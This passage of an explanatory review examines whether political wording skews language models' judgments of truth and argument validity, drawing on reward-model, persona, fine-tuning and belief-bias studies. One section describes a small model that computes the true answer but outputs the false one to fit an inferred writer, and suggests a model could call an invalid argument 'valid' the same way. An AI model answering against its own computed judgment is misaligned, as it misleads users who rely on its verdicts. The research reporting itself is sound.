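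The 0.88 correlation is weaker evidence of the training data's influence than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight points. The four pretraining datasets also have nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model should match a dataset it never saw about as well as the one it trained on. The researchers also say that the correlations do not establish causation.

The political labels partly track vocabulary. The classifier's instructions listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but they also included a document's policy positions and choice of coverage as criteria. The labels don't measure correctness, because a left-leaning document could be careful or full of mistakes.

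The researchers left out the data for OLMo 3's last training stage because it is mainly math and code. If other models are trained similarly, the stage that most directly rewards correct answers contains few political words. A model would have more opportunity to learn to associate political words with correctness earlier, from pretraining text or example answers.

### What reward models learn from true and false statements

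Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a link between correctness and political side in an experiment reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They turned Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, into reward models that score true statements above false ones. They trained each model on one of four datasets: facts about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia (FEVER), science questions (SciQ), questions meant to draw out false answers (TruthfulQA), or 4,000 simple true and false statements written by other language models.

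The finished reward models then scored TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for police reform to address systemic racism, and the right-leaning one calls for giving law enforcement more support and power. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

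Political content in the training data was one possible cause. Fulay and colleagues searched the data for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of the examples in TruthfulQA and less than 1% in each other dataset had political content, such as 35 science questions about climate change. They removed these examples before the training runs that produced the 11-of-12 result.

The other possible explanation was style. If false statements in the training data contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model might mark right-leaning statements down for their negations. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same data, using only counts of single words, word pairs and three-word sequences. It had no pretraining, so it could favor the left only through word patterns it had learned from the true and false statements.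 The classifier's political preference resembled the reward models' on the statements written by language models, but had no clear relation to theirs on the other three datasets.

One of the four datasets therefore supports the word explanation. The negative result on the other three is limited evidence against it, because the simple classifier can detect only exact sequences of up to three words. A pretrained model can group words by meaning and combine weak cues, so it might learn, for example, that a disapproving tone goes with falsehood. Several of the right-leaning examples that Fulay and colleagues print are complaints, such as that clean-energy subsidies distort the market, while the left-leaning examples beside them describe benefits.

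The belief explanation is also consistent with the result. A reward model trained to favor truth may score any statement by how believable it is to the model, and pretraining may have made left-leaning statements more believable. Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that models may have gained knowledge of politicized issues in pretraining.

The effect was small. In a regression across all 12 combinations, the general advantage for left-leaning statements was 0.05 reward points. Under the usual formula for reward models, the chance of preferring one statement to another is

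1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the difference between their scores. A gap of 0.05 corresponds to a 51% chance of preferring the left-leaning statement. For three existing reward models trained on human preferences, the general gap was 0.52, or about 63%. These are averages, so the gap within a particular pair could be much larger, in either direction.

With each topic's own term added to the general one, the models trained on truth favored the left by about 0.23 points on labor unions and 0.11 on renewable energy, but the right by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes. If they had learned a general rule that left wording is correct, they would favor the left on every topic. The pattern looks more like a collection of separate beliefs, though cues attached to individual words could also produce it.

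There seems to be no published replication on newer models. *Large Means Left* (2025) also found a left-leaning bias that grew with model size, but it measured the models' stance on questions from the German voting-advice tool Wahl-O-Mat. Those models had no special training on true and false statements.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence that training can change how a social cue affects judgments of truth. The study gave models claims that the US fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated, and varied the poster's job. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-2 32B was slightly more inclined to believe a claim from a line cook than the same claim from an accountant. After fine-tuning, it was slightly less inclined to believe the line cook, though the change was under one percentage point. A Llama model trained with much the same recipe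 changed in the same direction, but Meta's own training of the same base model did not have this effect.

AlDahoul and Zaki could also read the poster's job almost perfectly from OLMo-2's internal activity, both before and after training. Training changed only the job's effect on the model's answer. A lower-status job had pushed the model toward "true" and now pushed it toward "false". This reversal appeared when the model learned from example answers. Models also recognize political wording long before fine-tuning, so a slight skew in the data might be enough to cause a similar change. But none of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested was more skeptical of lower-status posters.

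### Whether one side's claims are more often false

If writers on one political side made more false claims, a language model could learn to associate their vocabulary with factual error. Research on American social media has repeatedly found such a difference, and the main dispute is over who decides what is false.

Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports on a study of 9,000 Twitter users from the 2020 election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. The Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Because critics of such findings object that the fact-checkers who rate the sites may lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 ordinary Republicans and Democrats. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation'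 Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the difference persisted even when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The researchers caution that people who share political news are not typical of the public, and that the pattern could differ at other times.

A site's rating is weak evidence about any particular article on it. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts on X using Community Notes, a program in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading. A note counts as helpful only if raters who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Of the posts with helpful notes, 70% came from Republicans and 30% from Democrats. A random sample of posts showed that Democrats posted more overall, so the difference is not due to Republicans posting more.

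The contributors still choose which posts to annotate. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites evidence that contributors annotate Republican posts more often, while users who request notes disproportionately target Democratic posts. *Request a Note* (2025) acknowledges that partisan choices about what to check may account for part of this difference. But Renault and colleagues found that 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. If contributors were simply overzealous about Republican posts, a smaller share of their notes on those posts should win approval from both sides.

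The accuracy of news outlets probably matters more for training data than the habits of people who share links. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses scores out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In a random sample of tweets, the middle half of those linking to left-leaning outlets pointed to sites scoring 80 to 100, compared with 30 to 69.5 for right-leaning outlets. These scores are for outlets that people link to, which may differ from those in a training set.

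Ratings of this kind are disputed. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) argues that one widely used source of outlet ratings is unfit for academic work and that its measure of bias grew out of a political effort to weaken a critical press. But in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025), Mosleh, Allen and Rand consider rater bias an unlikely explanation for right-leaning outlets' lower scores, because politically balanced groups of laypeople rate outlets much as professional fact-checkers do. That agreement makes a bias peculiar to fact-checkers less likely, but it doesn't show that an outlet's reputation matches its accuracy, since laypeople may just trust famous names.

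Fact-checkers also choose which statements to check. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Prominence, but not party, predicted how many checks a member received, and 20% of members received 90% of all checks. They did not test whether PolitiFact rates the two parties' statements by the same standard.

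PolitiFact's ratings serve as training data for language models. LIAR, a standard dataset, contains 12,800 statements rated by PolitiFact, along with each speaker's party. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warns that the statements are not a random sample, so a model that uses details about the speaker may learn a pattern that exists only in the dataset. PolitiFact may check a politician's few controversial falsehoods but not their many ordinary true statements. A speaker's party could therefore predict falsehood in LIAR even if it doesn't in politics generally.

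In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. Using signal detection theory, they found that Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, and that people on both sides were readier to call a headline true when it suited their politics. A reward model could learn both patterns if people's judgments of what is true shape preference data, but the experiments didn't test the accuracy of what people write.

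Even a large difference in misinformation rates may be a weak cue in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1% of left-worded posts and 0.23% of right-worded posts are misleading, and that there are equal numbers of each. The right-worded rate is 2.3 times the left-worded rate, but more than 99.7% of the posts in each group are not misleading. Learning to use the wording would reduce a model's average penalty by only about 0.0001, compared with 0.19 for the 80% reliable cue in the earlier set of 1,000 arguments.

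Dolmino 3 is a more heavily filtered, higher-quality dataset than Dolma 3, yet its left-to-right ratio is slightly lower. If right-leaning text in Dolma 3 were generally of much lower quality by the filter's standards, filtering should have raised the ratio. The lower ratio is only weak evidence against this, because the two datasets also draw on different sources and a quality filter may not detect false claims.

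### True claims and valid arguments

Even if text with right-wing vocabulary contains more false claims, its arguments could be valid just as often, because false premises don't make an argument invalid, as the toaster example showed.

Fact-checking can show that an argument is invalid only if it finds that the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. To find out whether one political side makes more such arguments, someone would have to rate premises and conclusions separately. The misinformation studies rate whole posts, headlines or outlets, so they can't distinguish a false premise from a bad inference.

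A model might still apply what it learned about factual correctness to arguments. Training text often calls a claim or an answer wrong without saying whether a fact or a step of reasoning was at fault, so a model could learn a single, general sense of "correct" that covers both. The reward models of Fulay and colleagues would be good for testing this. Nobody seems to have checked whether the ones that favor left-leaning statements also give higher scores to left-worded arguments when the logic is the same.

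To measure the cue directly, researchers would have to take arguments in both vocabularies from a pretraining dataset, replace the political markers with neutral terms, and ask trained judges which arguments are valid. Unlike the water-charge arguments, everyday arguments rarely state all their premises, so their validity depends on what a judge fills in. A judge who can still guess the writer's politics from the topic may be more generous to one side.

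## When wording tells the model what kind of writer is speaking

According to the writer explanation, a political word affects a model's verdicts because the model uses it to infer what kind of writer produced the text. Training favors this inference because making it from the first few lines helps the model predict the rest.

As an invented example, suppose half of all arguments come from careful writers and half from careless ones, and that 90% of the careful writers' arguments are valid, compared with 50% of the careless writers'. A model that can't follow the logic or tell which kind of writer it is reading does best by giving every argument a 70% chance of being valid, which results in an average penalty of 0.61. If it could tell the two groups apart, the average penalty would fall to 0.51, so training rewards the model for learning any cue that distinguishes careful writers from careless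 ones.

Political wording could be one such sign. Suppose careful writers use "undocumented migrants" 60% of the time and "illegal immigrants" 40% of the time, and careless writers do the reverse. Based on the term alone, the chance that the writer is careful is 60% or 40%, and the chance that the argument is valid is 74% or 66%. Suppose the argument is also in a formal style that is nine times as common among careful writers, whichever term they use. The chance that the writer is careful rises to 93% or 86%, and the chance that the argument is valid rises to 87% or 84%. The effect of the political term falls from 8 points to 3 because the style already provides strong evidence about the writer. If the term were instead a direct cue to validity, with the same initial 8-point effect, it would still make a difference of about 5 points in the formal text.

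*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that pretraining mixes documents from many sources without labels. It argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

### Tags that mark a reliable source

The closest controlled test of this idea uses tags that mean nothing until training gives them a meaning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. Some training examples were questions and answers about an alias, such as what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Others were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which tells the model that xyz is Cleopatra. The tag "qwerty"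 is a random string that replaces the word "define".

In the first stage of training, definitions with a reliable tag named a person who fit the answers about an alias, while definitions with an unreliable tag named someone who didn't. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers about that alias were false of Socrates. The definitions and questions were separate examples, so the model had to connect them through the alias.

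The second stage contained only accurate definitions of new aliases. Nothing in this data gave the model a reason to treat the tags differently. Yet the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag, because it had learned in the first stage to absorb statements with that tag more readily. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

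The researchers then varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. Cue reliability, α, was the share of people for whom the reliable tag came with a correct definition, and also the share for whom the unreliable tag came with a wrong one. At α = 0.5 the tags made no difference, and their effect grew as α rose. At 0.95 the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data could have shown which definitions were wrong.

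Political vocabulary probably has a much lower α than that. The invented misinformation rates in the previous section give a cue reliability of only 50.07%. To produce an effect like the one in this experiment, vocabulary would have to be far more strongly linked to accuracy, at least in some part of the training data.

The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has already learned something about the person. Current models are far larger and have learned far more, but the experiment used artificial data, and the researchers left testing on real training data for future work.

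The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen, and one result with this tag remains unexplained. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with either the reliable or the unreliable one. So on this question, the first stage doesn't seem to have taught the model to favor the reliable tag over an unfamiliar one. It may only have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more heavily. When the researchers merged the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

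All of this concerns learning facts, and the model never judged whether a conclusion follows from premises. The tags also seem to have affected the model while it was learning, not while it was answering. When it answered a question, the researchers could not recover from its internal activity which tag had gone with the alias. If political vocabulary worked like these tags, a model would absorb more of the claims made in one side's vocabulary, find that side's conclusions more believable, and then accept more arguments for them. The belief explanation would then cover this effect too. The effect could appear even in arguments with no political markers, since the markers would have influenced the model during training.

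In a variant of the experiment that comes somewhat closer to judging an argument, the researchers put each definition directly before the question, so the model could read it while answering. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and did the same with new aliases. A model could conceivably treat an argument's premises the same way, though judging validity means taking the premises as given, whatever their source.

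*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of source credibility using more realistic text. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible had no strong effect on how firmly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with lay language weakened the belief somewhat. This offers some evidence that style affects what a model absorbs, but the study didn't first train the model on text in which one style was more accurate, so any effect had to come from associations the model already had.

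Models may also follow a source without properly weighing its reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog* (2026), researchers gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction from a source whose accuracy they stated. A source that is right 25% of the time gives no information, and one that is never right rules out the option it picks. Both models still moved substantially toward the predicted option in both cases, and they moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. A model may therefore follow a writer more than the writer's accuracy justifies, even when it has been told that accuracy.

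### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi and colleagues looked for signs that models group writers by truthfulness. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA, the set about misconceptions that Fulay and colleagues also used. A simple classifier could predict with up to about 70% accuracy whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, based on the model's internal activity after it read the question but before it answered. The researchers take this as a sign that the model infers from the question what sort of writer should answer it.

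They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Something more general than facts must have carried over, since knowing the truth about blood types doesn't help with a question about the climate.

The model may not have adopted a persona, however. As the researchers acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer and a model could improve just by contradicting the question more often. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The fall to 31% after untruthful fine-tuning was much clearer.

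An experiment with arithmetic avoids such shortcuts because the researchers trained small transformers from scratch and controlled all the training data. They invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each equation in the training data began with a symbol for its writer, and each writer had a certain chance of using the true meaning of each operator.

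The main test had four operators and seven writers. In the training data, three writers used all four operators and the other four used only the first three. The test measured how the model completed equations by these four writers with the operator they had never used. In one version of the data, two of the three writers who used all the operators were truthful on every operator, and the third was untruthful on every operator. The model then gave mostly true answers for the writers who had been truthful on the first three operators and mostly false answers for those who had been untruthful, as would be expected if it had learned personas.

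In the other version, each of the three fully observed writers was truthful on a different pair of operators, with little overlap. The model had still seen true answers for every operator, but no group of writers was truthful throughout, and the clear pattern disappeared. The model gave false answers for the most truthful of the new writers. The known writer most similar to that new writer had been wrong about the fourth operator.

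In the experiment, the model generalized from a writer's record on some operators to an operator for which it had no record. A model might likewise generalize from a political group's accuracy about facts to the quality of its arguments. The misinformation figures could then affect its verdicts on validity, even if no group's arguments were less valid than another's. But the experiment also suggests that this requires groups to be consistently accurate or inaccurate. If writers on one political side are accurate about some subjects and inaccurate about others, their vocabulary is weak evidence about a new case.

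The researchers also tested whether the model calculated only the answer it was going to give. They trained simple classifiers to read answers from its internal activity just before it completed an equation. Depending on the writer, the classifiers recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than 50% of the time. The small model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the writer. A language model that did this with an argument could compute that the argument was invalid and still answer "valid" because it predicted that the writer would say so.

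Each equation in this set-up named its writer with a symbol, which made the writer's identity much easier to learn than in ordinary text, where a language model has to infer it. The true and false answers were also equally hard to calculate, but judging a real argument accurately may take more work than judging it carelessly.

### Assigned political identities

An experimenter can also tell a model who it is, rather than leave it to infer an identity from the wording. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave models 19 identities, including a Barack Obama supporter, a Donald Trump supporter, a lifelong Democrat and a lifelong Republican. They tested the models on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as law, physics and programming. Most of the results come from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

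The most striking political result was in college mathematics, where the model's accuracy was 39% lower in the role of a Trump supporter than in the role of an Obama supporter. The drop is relative, so if the model got 36 questions right as an Obama supporter, it would get about 22 right as a Trump supporter.

Refusals can't explain that drop. The model sometimes declined to answer in character, for example by saying that a Trump supporter focuses on the president's policies, not chemistry. But Gupta and colleagues calculated the 39% only from questions that the model answered in both roles. For the political identities in general, refusals made up less than 11% of errors, compared with 58% for a physically disabled person.

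The 39% figure is fragile because it comes from a single run on 99 questions, with one wording of the instruction. When the researchers averaged over three instructions and three runs of each, counting refusals as errors, college mathematics was not among the five subjects with the largest gaps between the two supporters.

| Subject | Relative drop in accuracy, Trump supporter compared with Obama supporter |
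|---|---|
| Python programming | 48.6% |
| Moral scenarios | 27.4% |
| College physics | 27.0% |
| Professional law | 16.9% |
| High school chemistry | 16.9% |

A test on logical fallacies, the closest of the 24 to judging arguments, was not among the five either. The largest drop between the lifelong Democrat and the lifelong Republican was 16.7%, in professional law. The two politicians' names seem to have mattered more than the parties.

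The instructions may account for much of the effect. One instructed the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" in its responses. To follow it, the model has to estimate how good a Trump supporter is at physics, and its estimate will reflect whatever stereotypes it has learned. The result shows that the model associated political identities with ability, but not that it would reason worse after reading a Trump supporter's argument without being asked to adopt a persona. In the same study, the newer GPT-4-Turbo showed smaller differences, with a gap of about 15% between the two supporters in some subjects.

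Later work on assigned identities has mostly found small effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured how 16 identities changed the probability a model gave to the right answer. For a student described in negative terms, the probability was 0.0027 lower on average, about a quarter of a percentage point. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), whose identities included political views, reports only slight differences from a model with no assigned identity. These studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so they don't directly refute the older result.

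The evidence on political reasoning is more divided. People often judge evidence more favorably when it supports their own side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025) found that models with assigned identities showed human-like motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models did not reproduce the human results, even when given demographic identities. Whether an identity changes a model's judgment seems to depend a good deal on the model and the test.

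### A political leaning learned from economics answers

Fine-tuning can give a model a political identity even when the training data never names one. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 questions about economics, such as what the best tax base is. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each, all in dry academic prose and limited to economics. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

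They then asked the models about ten other areas, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table below shows the average change over the ten areas. It also gives a score from OpinionsQA, a set of survey questions, which measures how much closer a model's answers are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

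| Fine-tuning data | Average change in lean | OpinionsQA score | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.047 | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.008 | 94.1% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.19 | 0.072 | 94.5% |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.034 | 94.8% |

The result doesn't depend on the scoring model, which might have political biases of its own. When the fine-tuned models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, the right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time and the left-trained model 84%. OpinionsQA also doesn't use a scoring model, and its scores moved modestly in the same directions.

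The shift was weaker in other conditions. In Gemma 3, a much smaller open model from Google, the average changes were −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and nearly removed the rightward one. This matters because a slanted dataset is usually part of a larger mixture in real training.

Graham and colleagues suggest that a model infers an identity from the answers and then applies it elsewhere, which fits the writer explanation. The effect of tone fits it too. When they rewrote the economics answers in a friendly assistant's voice but kept the content, the average rightward change fell from 0.20 to 0.13 and the average leftward change fell from 0.19 to 0.16.

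Their experiment on food safety is stronger evidence that style can convey an identity. They rewrote scientifically accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 to 1 for pushing back against users' dangerous false beliefs, the model trained on the originals scored 0.82 and the model trained on the rewritten versions scored 0.58. The rewriting was meant to preserve the content, but the example they print also replaces technical detail with household advice, so style may not be the only difference. The result also concerns the voice in which the model learned to answer, so it doesn't show whether a model becomes more credulous when a user writes in that voice, or adapts its judgment to a user's political wording.

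Another of their results looks more like word association than a persona. When the researchers asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in a path, the left-trained models chose "right" about 7 to 8 points less often than the original GPT-4.1, and the right-trained models chose it 3 to 5 points more often. The right-trained models also chose "starboard" over "port" more often. The choice between east and west, which has no such link to political words, hardly changed. A conservative economist has no obvious reason to prefer the right-hand path, so fine-tuning may have strengthened connections between words as well as an inferred identity.

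The political positions in the economics answers were obvious, unlike the trait in subliminal learning, which the training data does not mention at all. Because the left-leaning and right-leaning answers differed in both political vocabulary and political opinions, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Why school mathematics cannot reveal the bias

The mathematics scores are good evidence that a political leaning can spread without a general loss of ability. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety, it lost 16.2 points on the same mathematics test, so the test could detect a general decline in reasoning. Neither political leaning caused one. If right-leaning economics had led the model to imitate a writer who reasons badly about everything, its score should have fallen by much more than half a point.

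But a model could become biased in judging political arguments without any change in this score. The judge from the first section is right 82% of the time with a criterion of zero. Suppose fine-tuning gives it the separate criteria for left-worded and right-worded arguments described in that section, which produce a verdict shift of 20 points. On arguments with no political side, its criterion is still zero and its accuracy is still 82%.

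School mathematics problems have no political side either. A model with a strong political leaning has no reason to prefer 42 to 36 as the number of apples in a basket, so the belief explanation predicts no error. The problems also give no hint of the writer's politics, so the writer explanation predicts no difference between problems. The model has to answer with a number, so a greater readiness to say "valid" can't affect its answer.

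Putting political words into the problems would help only in part. If a model made more mistakes when the apples belonged to "illegal immigrants", that would show a loss of ability linked to the wording, but not whether the model had become more willing to accept a bad argument from one side. Graham and colleagues' left-trained and right-trained models would be well suited to testing this, because they started from the same model and trained on answers to the same questions. They would need to judge valid and invalid arguments in both vocabularies, including arguments whose conclusions neither side has reason to believe.

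## Why models mistake a believable conclusion for a valid argument

According to the belief explanation, a model accepts an argument more readily when its conclusion seems true. People do this too, and psychologists call it belief bias. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate it with two arguments about students. In the first, all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. In the second, all students read, some readers are professors, and therefore some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers who write essays or work as professors might include no students. People often accept the first argument but are much less likely to accept the second.

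In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues summarize, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

### Political beliefs and syllogisms

Liberals and conservatives find different political conclusions believable, so belief bias should push their judgments of validity in opposite directions. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested this in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, which reports three studies with 924, 1,489 and 1,109 people. The first study used 16 short arguments, half of them valid. One had the premises that dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and the conclusion that marijuana should be illegal. Half the conclusions suited liberals and half suited conservatives. Participants were told to assume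 the premises were true and to say only whether the conclusion followed.

More conservative participants accepted conservative conclusions more readily and liberal ones less readily. The odds ratio for this effect was 1.49 (1 would mean no effect), compared with 8.59 for an argument's validity, so logic still mattered a great deal. The political effect was about equally strong for valid and invalid arguments, so it changed which conclusions participants accepted without reducing their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

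The other two studies used more conversational arguments, such as one about what a judge believes about abortion. In the second, participants practiced on four simple arguments and saw the right answers before the test began, but the bias remained. In the third, which used a nationally representative sample of liberals and conservatives, the bias was weaker and appeared only for conservative conclusions. Participants judged 53% of the arguments correctly in the second study and 56% in the third, compared with 73% in the first. The later studies also asked whether the arguments were "logically sound". Someone who took this to include the truth of the premises could reasonably reject a valid argument because they doubted a premise, and still look biased.

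Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the nonpolitical arguments in the third study. In *When Political Ideology Undermines Logical Reasoning*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers write that participants' agreement with the conclusions entirely explained the bias. The belief explanation predicts this result.

Political premises can also seem true or false, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the conclusion. To deal with this, Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues put a made-up word in both premises (*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, 2023). In one argument, all abortions are mibs, all mibs are a personal choice, and therefore all abortions are a personal choice. Nobody has an opinion on whether abortions are mibs, so only the conclusion is believable or unbelievable. The table below, based on the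 largest of their four studies (439 Americans), shows the most liberal and most conservative participants' verdicts on political arguments, and everyone's verdicts on arguments about plain facts, such as whether steel hammers are hard.

| Participants | Conclusions | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | All arguments accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | Liberal | 87% | 60% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
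| Very liberal | Conservative | 74% | 48% | 61% | 63% |
| Very conservative | Liberal | 74% | 41% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Very conservative | Conservative | 91% | 60% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyone | True | 92% | 60% | 76% | 66% |
| Everyone | False | 74% | 33% | 53.5% | 70.5% |

The verdict shift is 12.5 points toward liberal conclusions among very liberal participants and 18 points toward conservative conclusions among very conservative ones. Neither group's accuracy differs by more than one point between liberal and conservative conclusions. The groups had only 43 and 39 members, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. The shift for plain facts is larger, at 22.5 points, so even people with strong political views seem to rely on a political belief less than people in general rely on a plain fact, such as that steel is hard.

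Keller and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller American studies, with 141 and 192 people, and a similar one in a study of 95 German students. Nearly all the students favored environmentalism. They accepted 52% of the invalid arguments with pro-environmental conclusions and 35% of those with anti-environmental ones.

In the largest study, a random half of the participants could earn 10 cents for each correct answer, which could nearly double their pay of $2.50. They averaged 16.3 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer didn't change the political pattern either. A larger sum might have worked better, but in opinion surveys, payments for accuracy have largely stopped people from knowingly giving answers that favor their side. That the payments had no such effect here suggests that participants misjudged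 the logic rather than knowingly answering wrong.

Better reasoning may not remove the bias. In an earlier American study that Keller and colleagues describe, people who tended to question their first impressions judged syllogisms more accurately overall, but they were as influenced by their politics as other people were.

Raters with this bias could pass it on to a reward model. But these experiments don't show whether political vocabulary has an effect of its own, because they changed what the conclusions claimed as well as their wording.

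### Models and people on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. The easiest task was to complete a comparison. For example, the right answer to "If puddles are bigger than seas" is that seas are smaller than puddles, even though this is false in reality. People and models both did well, and neither group's accuracy depended significantly on whether the right answer was believable.

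Judging syllogisms was harder, and here belief affected the answers of people and every model. The main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most models and most people depended more on the logic.

The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better with a familiar rule, such as one requiring anyone drinking alcohol to be at least 21. In this study, people scored no better than chance overall, and the models generally scored higher. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although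 for two of the models the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The Wason result concerns familiar and unfamiliar rules, so it is only loosely related to belief in a conclusion. Across the three tasks, content mattered least on the easiest one, which fits the toy model's prediction that a judge relies more on a cue when an argument is hard. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms with the same combination of logic and believability. But these models are long out of date, and the experiment measured only their answers, not what happened inside them.

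### Four accuracies and a content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues later studied the internal workings of ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They first measured the content effect with 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. The terms came from ten simple hierarchies, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half were false, such as "Some dogs are cats". About 42% of the arguments were valid.

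Their formula uses a model's accuracy, A, on four groups of arguments:

CE = ½ [(A of valid, plausible − A of valid, implausible) + (A of invalid, implausible − A of invalid, plausible)]

A content effect of 0 means plausibility makes no difference to the verdicts, and 1 means it decides all of them. Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the following accuracies when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

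| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.00% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | 67.50% | 98.04% |

The model accepted all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.92% of those with implausible ones, a gap of 39.08 points. It rejected 98.04% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.50% of those with plausible ones, a gap of 30.54 points. The average gap is 34.81 points, or a content effect of 0.348. The model's average accuracy was 83.8% for plausible conclusions and 79.5% for implausible ones, a difference of only about 4 points, because plausible conclusions raised accuracy on valid arguments and lowered it on invalid ones.

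The simplest remedy is to have the model reason step by step before it answers.

| Model | Content effect, direct answer | Content effect, chain of thought | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 82% | 95% |
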